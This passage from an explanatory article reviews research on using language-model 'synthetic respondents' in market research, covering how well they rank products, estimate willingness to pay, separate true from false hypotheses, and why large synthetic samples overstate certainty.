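Still, the models clearly used information from the product descriptions. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional statistical model on half of the surveys, using participants' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source. It reached a correlation attainment of 65% on the other half. GPT-4o with semantic similarity rating reached 88% on the same test without training on the surveys.

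### Realistic answers with a poor ranking

The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which the researchers removed the demographic details and asked Gemini to answer as a consumer. This panel ranked the products only slightly better than chance, even though it looked like their best, with a distribution similarity of 0.91 and average ratings close to the human average of 4.0. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, it would agree with people on about 55% of pairs.

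Maier and colleagues report a smaller drop in their main text, where removing demographics lowered correlation attainment from 92% to 50%. Each figure comes from whichever of the six anchor sets worked best, which they could identify only because they already had the human answers. Averaged across all six sets, as in the headline result, attainment fell from 90.6% to 15.5%. Attainment was higher in other runs without demographics, averaging 47% for GPT-4o and 57% for Gemini when the models read text, but every such run ranked the products worse than the same setup with demographics.

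A panel can look realistic and rank badly because the two measures test different things. To calculate distribution similarity, one takes the share of people who answered 1, then the share who answered 2 or below, and so on up the scale. The largest gap between the human and synthetic shares, subtracted from 1, is the score. Suppose real shoppers rated two of the cleaning firm's products like this:

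| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet | 4% | 6% | 15% | 36% | 39% | 4.0 |
| Unscented spray | 3% | 5% | 14% | 35% | 43% | 4.1 |

Suppose a synthetic panel returned the tablet's row for both products. It would score a perfect 1 on the tablet and 0.96 on the spray, but you couldn't tell from its answers which product shoppers prefer. The ratings of the 57 products in the study were similarly close, so a model that had learned only that people tend to give new toothpastes a 4 or a 5 could match all 57 charts fairly well.

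Direct ratings show the opposite. GPT-4o almost always answered 3, which is unrealistic, but its occasional 2s and 4s mostly went to the right products. Direct ratings are therefore better for ranking products, but a firm that wants to know whether the tablet will reach 3.5 needs the method that produces a realistic spread of ratings.

Surprisingly, knowing a shopper's age and income helps a model tell a good product from a bad one. Maier and colleagues think that, without a detailed persona, models rate everything positively and make too little use of the product description. Another explanation may be that the surveys had different participants, and people with money problems gave lower ratings. If some surveys included more of these people, a model that knew the participants' incomes could predict a lower average without reading anything about the product. The study does not separate these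 explanations. If the second is partly right, the cleaning firm should expect a less accurate ranking than the study found, because it shows every product to the same 300 personas.

### What people would pay

As Maier and colleagues themselves suggest, personal-care products are a favourable case for synthetic respondents because people discuss them so much online. Tigre and Souto (2026) argue in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* that evidence of accuracy applies only to the kind of question, model version, prompt, population and time that were tested. A synthetic panel that ranks toothpastes accurately may therefore still misjudge how much consumers would pay for them.

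Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, tested willingness to pay, the amount that a feature adds to what a person would spend. They did not ask for this amount directly, since people find it hard to give. They used conjoint studies, offering two versions at a time and the option of buying neither. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature, and each extra dollar of price, changes the chance that people choose a version. Dividing one by the other gives willingness to pay. In a pilot study with an early GPT-3.5 model, the calculation for fluoride in toothpaste was:

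1.647 ÷ 0.484 ≈ $3.40

An earlier study of real people had estimated $3.27. The pilot was less accurate for deodorant, where the model's choices implied that consumers would pay $0.91 to avoid aluminium, less than half the human figure of $1.97.

The researchers then ran five new studies of toothpaste, laptops and tablets with about 300 people each, and repeated them with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the results were good. The model's estimates of what people would pay for more laptop storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures. Other estimates had the wrong sign. The model's choices implied that people would pay less for the MacBook brand and for larger screens, when in fact they valued both.

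The figures also changed when they should not have. In a simple toothpaste study, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the value of fluoride between $4.42 and $4.95. When the researchers added flavours and more combinations of brands, its estimate rose to $8.20. Real people in the more complicated study valued fluoride at $2.60.

The worst errors concerned new features. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers put the value of a built-in laptop projector at about $1,074, nearly three times what people's answers did. They also implied that shoppers would pay extra for toothpaste that tastes of cucumber or pancakes. Real shoppers disliked both flavours and would have needed a discount of about $7 to choose pancake over mint. Brand and colleagues think the model overstated people's interest in trying new things, since it was more likely to choose to buy nothing when the new flavours were not on offer.

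Fine-tuning helped with some of this. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the 3,600 answers from their ordinary laptop study, in which 300 people made 12 choices each. None of these laptops had a projector, yet the model's estimate for the projector then came very close to the human one. After similar training on ordinary toothpaste, the model correctly gave both strange flavours a negative value, though it put pancake at −$2.40 instead of −$7.

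The benefit of fine-tuning on laptops did not extend to tablets. The model's tablet estimates for brand, storage and memory moved further from people's, and its estimate for screen size switched to the wrong sign. Fine-tuning also did not teach the model how groups differ. Women in the study would pay $249 more for a MacBook than for the alternative, while men would pay $50 less. The fine-tuned model estimated that women would pay $57 more and men $45 more.

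Newer models may do better. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-4o valued the projector at about $333, close to the human figure. But this is one feature, and on ordinary laptops the estimates still differed between the models that Brand and colleagues compared. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet greatly overvalued the MacBook brand. Brand and colleagues have themselves become more cautious. In their abstract, as revised in April 2026, they describe the models' estimates as "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" and recommend them as a supplement to human studies.

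Overestimates also occur outside consumer goods. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models make a series of travel choices on a user's behalf. These choices generally implied a higher willingness to pay than human benchmarks, though changing the prompt could shift it. An assistant that chooses for someone else is not quite a synthetic respondent, but a firm that used either to set a price would probably set it too high.

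### Logos and pictures

Many pre-tests concern visual designs, such as logos or packages. In *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, Tsai and Lai (2026) repeated six well-known marketing experiments with synthetic respondents to test whether models react to images as people do. In one original experiment, people thought a sofa would be more comfortable if its maker's logo was round, and more durable if the logo was angular. In another, people judged a product with more intense colours to be larger.

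Tsai and Lai used GPT-4o-mini (2024) and GPT-5.4-mini (2026), each with two prompt formats, for a total of four configurations. They matched the number of synthetic respondents to the original human samples, which ranged from 69 to 220 people. They asked for ratings and also checked whether the models could detect the feature being tested, for example by asking how angular the logo was.

All four configurations passed every one of these checks, but none reproduced more than two of the six human effects. GPT-4o-mini reproduced one, rating brands with more descriptive logos as more authentic. GPT-5.4-mini missed that one but reproduced two others, the effect of colour on size and the effect of round logos on comfort.

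The older model reversed the comfort effect. On average, it rated sofas with an angular logo 6.8 for comfort and those with a round logo 6.5, a statistically significant difference. Its written explanations associated angular logos with better support. Because support is a reasonable thing to want in a sofa, a company could easily find these explanations convincing and choose the wrong logo.

Tsai and Lai brought the models' average answers closer to human answers by including the original study's theory or results in the prompt, and this worked much better on the newer model. Even then, the synthetic answers had less than half the spread of human ones. A firm with a new logo also has no such results to include.

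These results don't settle what models can do with images, because both models are small, cheap versions and larger ones may have learned more of the associations. The original findings could also be wrong, since some came from fewer than 100 people, and Tsai and Lai treat them as a benchmark, not the truth. But all six studies appeared years before the models' training ended, so one might have expected the models to have an advantage.

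### Coffee that nobody has tasted

The survey company Verasight ran a test closer to everyday market research. Morris and Leff (2025), in *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, asked 1,519 American adults about coffee and put the same questions to GPT-5, using personas with each person's demographics. The percentage of synthetic respondents who chose each possible answer differed from the percentage of people who did by an average of 19.8 percentage points. In the company's earlier test on political questions, the average gap was 3.0 points.

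The synthetic panel reported drinking coffee far more often than real people did. In the human survey, 56% of adults said they drank it at least once a day and 17% said they never did. In the synthetic panel, the figures were 91% and zero. Similarly, 47% of people and 92% of synthetic respondents said they had bought coffee from the chain Dunkin' in the past year.

The panel also chose between six imaginary autumn drinks. People were divided, with four drinks each getting between 18% and 21% of the vote and a slight preference for those described as silky or creamy. Among the synthetic respondents, 66% chose a smoky pumpkin latte called Autumn Ember, so a coffee chain that saw only their answers would think it had a clear winner.

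Morris and Leff then added information about each person's coffee habits, such as how often they drank lattes and how much they spent. This reduced the average error on the imaginary drinks from 18 points to 11, and on a question about Starbucks' prices from 20 points to 9. When they also asked how likely respondents were to recommend four coffee brands, the synthetic panel was too negative about all four, so models are not always too positive.

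Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when synthetic panels do badly. It also used the weakest method of asking, which was to make GPT-5 pick one of the listed answers. Maier and colleagues found that this kind of question gives unrealistic distributions even when the ranking is good. A better method might therefore have produced a less lopsided vote, but it is less clear that it would have produced the right winner. Many firms that build their own panels will also ask this way because it is the easiest.

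Popular AI describes a more favourable result from the Nürnberg Institute for Market Decisions, in which synthetic and real consumers agreed on brand choices about 79% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how often always guessing the most popular brand would be right. The synthetic consumers were also too positive about brands and too similar to one another. Semantic similarity rating made their answers look more realistic but did not remove either problem.

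### What households actually bought

All of these studies compare a model with people's answers. Even the coffee purchases were self-reported. Evidence about behaviour is scarcer. Some researchers have compared simulated sales conversations with whether real customers paid, and others have used grocery store records.

Adriana Rocha, who has founded two companies in this field, describes a test of the second kind in Research World's *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans*. Rocha's team used The Complete Journey, a public dataset of two years of purchases by 2,500 American households. For each household, they calculated 39 measures of behaviour, such as how often it shopped and how loyal it was to brands. Then they asked six AI models how the household would react in 22 situations, including price rises and a change in store layout.

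The models' answers matched the records only weakly. The companion article, Research World's *Why Your AI Persona is Lying to You*, reports an average correlation of 0.31 for traits people might use to describe themselves, such as being careful about prices, and 0.12 for shopping frequency and basket size. Rocha's explanation is that a model can play a bargain hunter, but there is no such role for someone who shops 2.3 times a week.

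No model could simulate a household that always bought the same brand. The synthetic shopper switched to something cheaper when the price went up, even though the prompt described a completely loyal customer. If the cleaning firm's new tablet had to win customers from an established spray, the panel would make them look too easy to win.

When the researchers added personality scores to a household's purchase history, every model's predictions became less accurate. Rocha thinks the models role-played the personality in the scores and gave less weight to the purchases. A simulated household with a high score for openness would try new brands, whatever the real household had bought.

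Rocha concludes that synthetic consumers are useful for testing concepts but not for predicting purchases. The conclusion about purchases follows from the grocery data, but the one about concepts has less support because it relies partly on an experiment in which models answered a personality questionnaire in line with scores the researchers had put in the prompt. This shows that the models can follow a description, but not that they can predict which concepts real people will like.

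A more recent study, *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026), used the same dataset and got better results. The researchers used Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-6 Luna to simulate shoppers in a store, where they looked at pictures of the shelves. Each synthetic shopper represented a real household and received a summary of that household's purchases over 39 weeks, including its usual products. The researchers then compared the synthetic baskets with what the households bought over the next 14 weeks.

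*TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulator that generates synthetic shopping baskets for households, and reports that the mix of products on its receipts came close to matching real ones. On average, a product type in a synthetic basket appeared in 29.1% of the household's later trips. When one of the household's own past trips was used instead, the average was 28.8%. The synthetic shoppers therefore predicted later purchases as well as an old receipt did. This is a real achievement for a simulation, but a store that already has the receipts can get the same result without a language model.

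The models were more useful where the records held less information. In two separate tests, the synthetic shoppers were given only a description of the household and average purchase rates for each age group. Their differences between groups had correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 with the real ones, compared with 0.13 for a statistical model trained on 383 households. In Taiwan, customers who live far from a store buy 1.33 times as many items per trip as those who live near it. The synthetic shoppers bought 1.30 times as many, although their American data included nothing about distance.

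The simulated shoppers also reacted plausibly to prices. When a product's price rose by 1%, they bought about 1.1% less of it. This falls within the wide range of estimates from real shops, from 0.7% for items at Walmart to an average of 2.6% across published studies. A rule in the simulator caused part of the reaction, but most of it remained when the researchers removed the rule.

In a separate test, the researchers showed the models a single shelf of 12 products and asked them to choose one. The models could read the price tags almost perfectly, but prices had no clear effect on their choices unless the prompt described a shopper on a budget. When it did, the models reacted to price about as strongly as real shoppers, except GPT-6 Luna, which reacted much more strongly. A firm could therefore get very different answers about price from the same model by changing a few words in the persona.

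The models' choices also depended on each product's letter and its position in the picture. Labelling a product A multiplied the odds that a model would choose it by between 2.3 and 8.8, compared with an average letter. Products at the top of the picture also had an advantage over those at the bottom, and it was several times larger than it is with people. If the cleaning firm put its tablet in the top left corner and called it option A, the tablet could win for those reasons alone. Kim and colleagues show how to estimate and remove these effects, and a firm can also reduce them by changing the order and letters from one respondent to the next.

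Two of the three authors work for Intellicia, which released an earlier version of the simulator, and the third built the current one. However, they used public data and tested the simulated shoppers on purchases from a later period, which makes the results easier for others to check.

Neither grocery study tested a product that was new to the market. The synthetic shoppers could draw on years of household receipts for milk and shampoo, but no receipts exist for a new product such as a dissolving cleaning tablet. To test a panel on new products, a company would have to record the panel's predictions before launch and compare them with later sales. It would also have to launch some of the products the panel ranked last, which few companies would pay to do.

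## How well do they separate true hypotheses from false ones?

A firm can use a synthetic panel to screen ideas even if the panel doesn't copy real shoppers exactly, as long as true hypotheses pass the screen much more often than false ones. Medical tests have to meet the same requirement, and the arithmetic doctors use for them works here too.

### Thirty true hypotheses in a hundred

Suppose the cleaning firm has 100 hypotheses, such as "Offering a refill subscription makes shoppers more likely to buy the tablet". Thirty are true and 70 are false, but the firm doesn't know which. The panel's true-positive rate is the share of true hypotheses that pass the screen, and its false-positive rate is the share of false ones that pass.

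If a firm tests 100 hypotheses, 30 of which are true, with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 70%, 24 true hypotheses and 49 false ones pass. About 33% of the 73 hypotheses on the shortlist are true, compared with 30% at the start. Choosing 73 at random would keep about 22 true ones, so the simulation adds about two.

The result is very different if the false-positive rate is 20%:

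| | False-positive rate 70% | False-positive rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that pass | 24 | 24 |
| False hypotheses that pass | 49 | 14 |
| Share of the shortlist that is true | 33% | 63% |
| True hypotheses rejected | 6 | 6 |

The true-positive rate is 80% in both columns, so the difference between a useful screen and a nearly useless one comes from the false-positive rate. A vendor that advertises only how many known findings its panel reproduced leaves out that rate.

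The likelihood ratio combines the two rates:

likelihood ratio = true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate

The likelihood ratio of a pass is 1.14 for the worse panel and 4 for the better one. Multiplying the odds that a hypothesis is true by this ratio gives the odds after it passes, so a pass with a ratio of 1 is no evidence. The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. A pass from the worse panel raises them to 0.49, a probability of 33%, and a pass from the better panel raises them to 1.71, a probability of 63%.

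Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply this formula to AI-generated results in science. They argue that the false-positive rate usually matters more, because a genuine result nearly always looks convincing. Developers train generative models to produce plausible output, which also makes the models good at producing convincing results when there is no real effect. A firm can use negative controls, test cases where no effect should appear, to measure how often this happens.

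The share of true hypotheses on the shortlist also depends on how many were true to begin with. If only 10 of the 100 hypotheses were true, the better panel would pass 8 true ones and 18 false ones, so 31% of its shortlist would be true.

### What GPT-4 found in 154 experiments

*Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) is the largest attempt to measure both rates. It repeated 154 published psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant, covering 618 main effects (the average difference that a single factor makes). GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of the effects that people had shown, in the same direction and at a statistically significant size (too large to put down to chance by the usual standard). But where the original experiments had found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced one 71.6% of the time.

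These figures give a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Among the cleaning firm's 100 hypotheses, about 23 true ones and 50 false ones would pass, raising the share that is true from 30% to 31%.

That may be slightly too harsh. A significant result in the wrong direction would count against a hypothesis like "Shoppers prefer the tablet", so fewer false hypotheses would pass if the 71.6% includes results in both directions. In the extreme case where half of those results went the wrong way, the false-positive rate would be about 36% and the likelihood ratio about 2.

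GPT-4 did worse on interaction effects, where the effect of one factor depends on another, such as a discount that works better on people under 35. It reproduced 47.0% of these effects.

The team later expanded the study to 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the three models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and found significant results for 68% to 83% of the effects that were absent in people. The highest figures in the two ranges may belong to different models, but even the most favourable pairing, 81% and 68%, gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Hullman and colleagues note that in one comparison the share of main effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. All three models are now well behind the best available.

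### Were the missing effects really missing?

Li Ning, who led the team, suggests that the human experiments are partly to blame for the mismatches. People are easily distracted, which makes their answers noisy. An experiment with too few participants is underpowered, meaning it can easily miss a real effect. If that happened in the original studies, GPT-4 may sometimes have been right when it was counted as wrong.

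This must be true of some cases, but it would have to be true of nearly all of them to rescue the method. The 71.6% is a mixture:

71.6% = (share of real effects × true-positive rate) + (share of absent effects × false-positive rate)

If half of the apparently absent effects were real and GPT-4 detected them at its usual rate of 76%, its false-positive rate on the other half would still be 67%. For that rate to fall to 20%, about 92% of the apparently absent effects would have to be real, or about 65% if GPT-4 detected every real effect.

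Noise in the human studies also weakens the good result. Some of the published effects were probably flukes, and a model that reproduces a fluke has not identified a true hypothesis.

One way to avoid both problems is to compare models with larger and more careful human studies. Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, used Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology studies on very large samples. About half of the original findings they selected had held up. In their pilot, models playing varied personas agreed with Many Labs 2 on 55.6% of the findings that held up and 14.3% of those that did not. These percentages fit five out of nine and one out of seven, which are too few findings to support a firm conclusion.

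Other researchers test models only on effects they have good reason to believe are real. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores models only on hypotheses that independent human studies later supported. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, used nine operations-management experiments from a large replication project, including one on how waiting times affect purchases. The models they tested, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, reproduced most of the effects.

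Both approaches measure the true-positive rate more cleanly, but neither measures the false-positive rate. A model that found the expected effect in every experiment, even where no effect exists, would therefore get a perfect detection score.

### Better results from 70 experiments

A 2026 *Nature* study by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues is much more encouraging. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, meaning they had recorded their plans in advance. Many of the experiments tested how a message changes people's attitudes.

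Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as people who had seen each version of the material. They subtracted the average answer to one version from the average answer to another and compared the difference with the real effect.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. The correlation was also high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training ended, so memorized results don't fully explain it.

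The predictions were less accurate on a second set of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, though still comparable to the pooled forecasts of experts. A megastudy compares many treatments on the same outcome, such as 20 messages that all aim to increase vaccination. This is closer to the cleaning firm's problem of choosing between ten products for the same shoppers. In a collection of unrelated experiments, some of a model's accuracy may come from predicting larger effects on topics where people change their minds more easily. That would not help the firm compare a tablet with a spray.

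In the same study, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, a result the economist Steve Bickley highlights. The cleaning firm might therefore do better to average the panel's scores with its product team's than to rely on the panel's alone.

### Why both studies can be right

The same model could predict effects well in one study and find many non-existent ones in another because ranking effects is easier than deciding whether an effect exists.

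Suppose the cleaning firm tests five new labels against its current one. The synthetic panel doubles every real effect on purchase intent and then adds 0.1 because it likes anything new:

| New label | Real effect | Synthetic effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The two columns are perfectly correlated, so a firm that wants the best label will correctly choose E, but one that wants to know which labels work at all will wrongly conclude that A and B do. The added 0.1 causes this mistake, since doubling zero would still give zero.

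Whether 0.10 is statistically significant depends on how much the answers vary. If 150 real people see each label and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1 (roughly their typical distance from the average), a difference must be about 0.23 to be significant. Synthetic respondents often give more similar answers. If their standard deviation is 0.4, a difference of 0.09 is enough, and the differences for all five labels are significant. Li similarly explains his team's results by saying that the model is essentially the same participant each time, so the differences within each group are small and the differences between groups stand out.

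The figures of 76.0% and 71.6% therefore describe GPT-4 when the pass mark is statistical significance. A firm that passes only the top two of ten ideas is using a stricter pass mark, which should let through fewer false hypotheses but also fewer true ones. The published rates are not enough to calculate the likelihood ratio at that stricter mark.

The two studies also used different human evidence. Hullman and colleagues report a correlation between synthetic and human effect sizes of roughly 0.5 for the study by Cui's team and 0.85 for the 70 survey experiments. Some of that gap may come from noise in the published psychology results, which would lower the correlation even if a model predicted every true effect perfectly.

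### Picking the best of ten

A correlation of 0.5 is still useful for ranking. Suppose the true appeal of the firm's ten ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and so do the panel's scores. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the firm picks the idea with the highest synthetic score, its average gain over a random pick is:

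0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations

If the ideas' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 points on the five-point scale, that is a gain of about 0.15 points, compared with 0.31 for a perfect predictor.

The firm can afford to test two ideas on people. If the panel chooses them and the human test always identifies the better one, the average gain is about 1.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 if the firm chooses them at random. So even a fairly inaccurate panel can double the average gain from human research, although the best of the ten ideas would reach the human test only about half the time.

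This assumes the panel's errors are random. Any ranking also has a top two, even if shoppers would dislike all ten ideas, so the firm can learn only from the human test whether the winner is worth launching.

### Twice the real size

Bickley writes that in the *Nature* study, GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size. In the 2024 study by Cui and colleagues, only 19.44% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of its estimates were above the original interval.

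This matters when the firm plans its human test, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Suppose the panel's estimate of a new label's effect is 0.4 standard deviations. The firm would need about 100 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. If the real effect is 0.2, it needs about 400 per label. A test with 100 per label will probably miss the effect, and the firm will drop a label that works.

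The size of the exaggeration depends on the model, so halving every synthetic effect would not reliably correct it. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some also saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. Seeing the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in those of Llama 3.2, a much smaller model. Halving the effects would have moved GPT-5.2's estimate further from the human result and left Llama's far too high.

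GPT-5.2 also came closest to people in how much the labels changed the ratings of particular headlines. This suggests that newer, larger models may exaggerate less. But this is one experiment, and because the labels did affect people, it can't measure how often GPT-5.2 shows effects that people don't.

### Tests on real customers

Most of these experiments measured what people said. Companies also run A/B tests, which show different visitors two versions of a web page or product and compare what they do. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar and Perelli, 2026) used Amazon's anonymised records of real behaviour to build synthetic users and had them predict the results of 40 A/B tests. The best configuration predicted the direction of the result correctly 75% to 80% of the time, depending on the measure.

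That is well above a coin toss, and the Amazon researchers see it as a promising way to screen experiments. But with only 40 tests, if the model got 30 right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Choosing the best of several configurations also tends to overstate accuracy.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, reports a weaker result from the company Squoosh. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the winners of 330 real A/B tests from screenshots, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.141, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each version won half the time, about 57% of the predictions would be right.

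Squoosh's team also found that 44% of the recorded "winners" came from tests without a statistically significant difference. The model agreed with these doubtful labels more often than with the reliable ones. According to Dooskin, this happened because the model and the people who compiled the cases shared ideas about what a good web page looks like. Doubtful winners in a benchmark can therefore make a model look better than it is, while missed effects can make it look worse.

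The two studies are not directly comparable, because Amazon's synthetic users had records of real customers' behaviour, while Squoosh used a single model as a judge. Dooskin argues that the model's confident predictions are an exception to the poor overall result, so a firm might use only those and test the other hypotheses on people.

### Burke's three out of five

Burke, a research consultancy, said in a press release that synthetic panels with the commonly cited accuracy of 80% led to false conclusions in "roughly 60% of tested business scenarios" (Burke, 2026).

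In *Measure, generate or simulate?*, Mangoff, who works at Burke, describes some of the company's method. Burke surveyed 5,000 people, created 1,000 synthetic personas and compared several sets of data with the human answers. The fully synthetic panel understated how strongly people wanted to save money and how often they shopped online. Mangoff says the synthetic data gave a different answer "three out of five times".

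If a recommendation depends on four independent findings, each with an 80% chance of being right, there is a 59% chance that at least one is wrong. A small error can also reverse a decision, for example if 52% of real shoppers prefer the tablet but the panel's figure is 48%.

But neither Mangoff nor the press release gives the number of scenarios, describes them or explains what counted as a different answer. Three out of five could be a proportion of hundreds of comparisons or a count from only five scenarios, so a firm shouldn't use the figure to estimate its own risk.

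Burke also has a commercial interest, since it sells market research and used the same press release to launch its own framework for judging synthetic data. It favours statistical models that extend a set of human answers, and reports that a dataset with 25% generated answers closely matched a fully human one. A close match is to be expected, because the other 75% of the answers came from people.

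Burke sees a use for synthetic personas in screening. In one project they were not reliable enough to pick the winner from 92 ideas, but Mangoff says they helped reduce the field to a workable shortlist. He does not say whether anyone tested the rejected ideas.

### True but surprising

In the worked example with 30 true hypotheses, the panel wrongly rejects six, and the harm depends on which six. If 24 of the true hypotheses are what everyone expects and six are surprising, a panel could pass all the expected ones and reject all the surprising ones. Its true-positive rate would still be 80%, even though it had rejected every true hypothesis the firm didn't already suspect.

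*Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?* (Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos, 2026) reports errors of this kind. Miklian and Hoelscher had surveyed 420 software developers and other tech workers in Silicon Valley about ethics and politics at work. In November 2025 the researchers gave the questionnaire to five AI models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and had each one generate 420 synthetic respondents.

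The models produced believable ages, backgrounds and political views, but only about 30% of the synthetic respondents said they would build a feature that restricted people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with 74% of the real ones. Anyone screening the hypothesis "Most developers would comply" with the models would have dropped it. The models also portrayed political centrists as the sensible middle, when the real centrists were the least concerned about ethical problems.

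Miklian and colleagues think the models repeated conventional wisdom, perhaps because companies' public statements about ethics are much easier to find than developers' private compromises. They say that they, too, had expected most developers to refuse.

This is limited evidence. The researchers singled out the results that had surprised them, so any forecaster who shared their expectations would have done badly on those questions. Surprising results are also more likely than expected ones to be flukes, and this was a single survey of what people say they would do. Asking a model to generate hundreds of respondents from a questionnaire is cruder than giving it one detailed persona at a time.

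The cleaning firm should still worry about the same pattern. Suppose people with allergies dislike the unscented spray because they can't tell whether they have cleaned a surface. If few people have written about this, a synthetic panel might reject the hypothesis with great confidence.

Asking several models may not help much. Miklian and colleagues found that the five models' answers were more similar to one another than to the human answers. If five models each have a likelihood ratio of 4, a hypothesis that passes all five has a combined ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024, when their errors are independent, but only 4 when they all make the same errors. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue more generally that AI-generated results that share a model or a shortcut are worth far fewer independent observations than the number of results.

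## Why does a large synthetic sample look more certain than it is?

Asking several models adds little evidence if they all make the same errors. Asking one model thousands of times has the same weakness, but the error bars shrink with every batch of answers, so the weakness is harder to notice and the firm ends up with false confidence.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose the cleaning firm wants to know the average rating that all shoppers would give its tablet. Its estimate can be wrong by chance, for example because the sample happened to include some keen buyers. It can also be wrong because of bias, an error that stays the same however many answers the firm collects. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, combines the two:

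mean squared error = bias² + variance ÷ n

Here n is the number of answers, and the variance is the square of their standard deviation. Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term.

In the digital-twin study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answers differed from people's by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations across 164 outcomes. The table below uses a bias of 0.35 and assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point for both people and synthetic respondents.

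| Synthetic answers | Bias² | Variance ÷ n | Mean squared error | 95% interval | Real people needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1225 | 0.1000 | 0.2225 | ±0.62 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.1225 | 0.0100 | 0.1325 | ±0.20 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1225 | 0.0010 | 0.1235 | ±0.06 | 8.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1225 | 0.0001 | 0.1226 | ±0.02 | 8.2 |

The 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the estimate by 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of answers. With 10,000 answers, that distance is only 0.02, while the true value is 0.35 away from the estimate.

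The last column assumes an unbiased random sample of people, whose mean squared error is 1 ÷ n. Setting that equal to 0.1226 gives about eight people, which Peng and colleagues round to about 10. Real surveys have some bias too, so the comparison slightly favours them. But eight real shoppers would give an interval of about ±0.7, wide enough for the firm to see that it shouldn't rely on them. Going from 100 synthetic answers to 10,000 makes the interval ten times narrower but improves accuracy less than adding one more real shopper would.

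Comparisons between products can be much more accurate, because bias shared by both products cancels out. If the panel over-rates the tablet by 0.35 and the ready-mixed spray by 0.25, the difference between them is off by only 0.10, which is as accurate as testing each product on 200 real people. If the panel instead over-rates one by 0.35 and under-rates the other by 0.35, the error bars look the same, but the difference is off by 0.70, which is about as accurate as testing each product on four people.

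### Ten thousand calls to one model

Chance errors shrink as a human sample grows because people's quirks are largely unrelated. One shopper dislikes tablets after a bad experience with a dishwasher, another loves anything refillable, and over many shoppers these differences average out. But a model that overrates refillable products will tend to do so across calls, whichever persona it receives.

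The confidence interval is still correct for the average that the model's answers would approach if the firm kept asking forever, but it is a mistake to read it as an interval for shoppers' average answer.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) compares the model to a call centre with a few real people inside, where each question goes to one of them at random. A firm could phone 10,000 times and learn precisely what those few people think, but it would learn nothing about anyone else. With a bias of 0.35, the call centre would have about eight people.

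In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, 40% of real people would answer a question correctly, but 60% of synthetic respondents do. A confidence interval calculated from the synthetic answers includes the true figure when the sample is tiny, but misses it from about 18 answers onwards. Huang and colleagues therefore propose limiting how many synthetic answers are used to calculate an interval. They set the limit based on how the model did on earlier questions that people had also answered.

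Asking the same persona again is not equivalent to asking another person. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, asked GPT-5-mini 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. Any two answers from the same persona to the same question were identical 70.5% of the time. The variation between repeats was only 12% as large as the variation that remained among real people after accounting for the persona details.

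### Answers that are too alike

Synthetic answers usually vary less than people's. This is called variance compression, and it narrows the confidence interval further.

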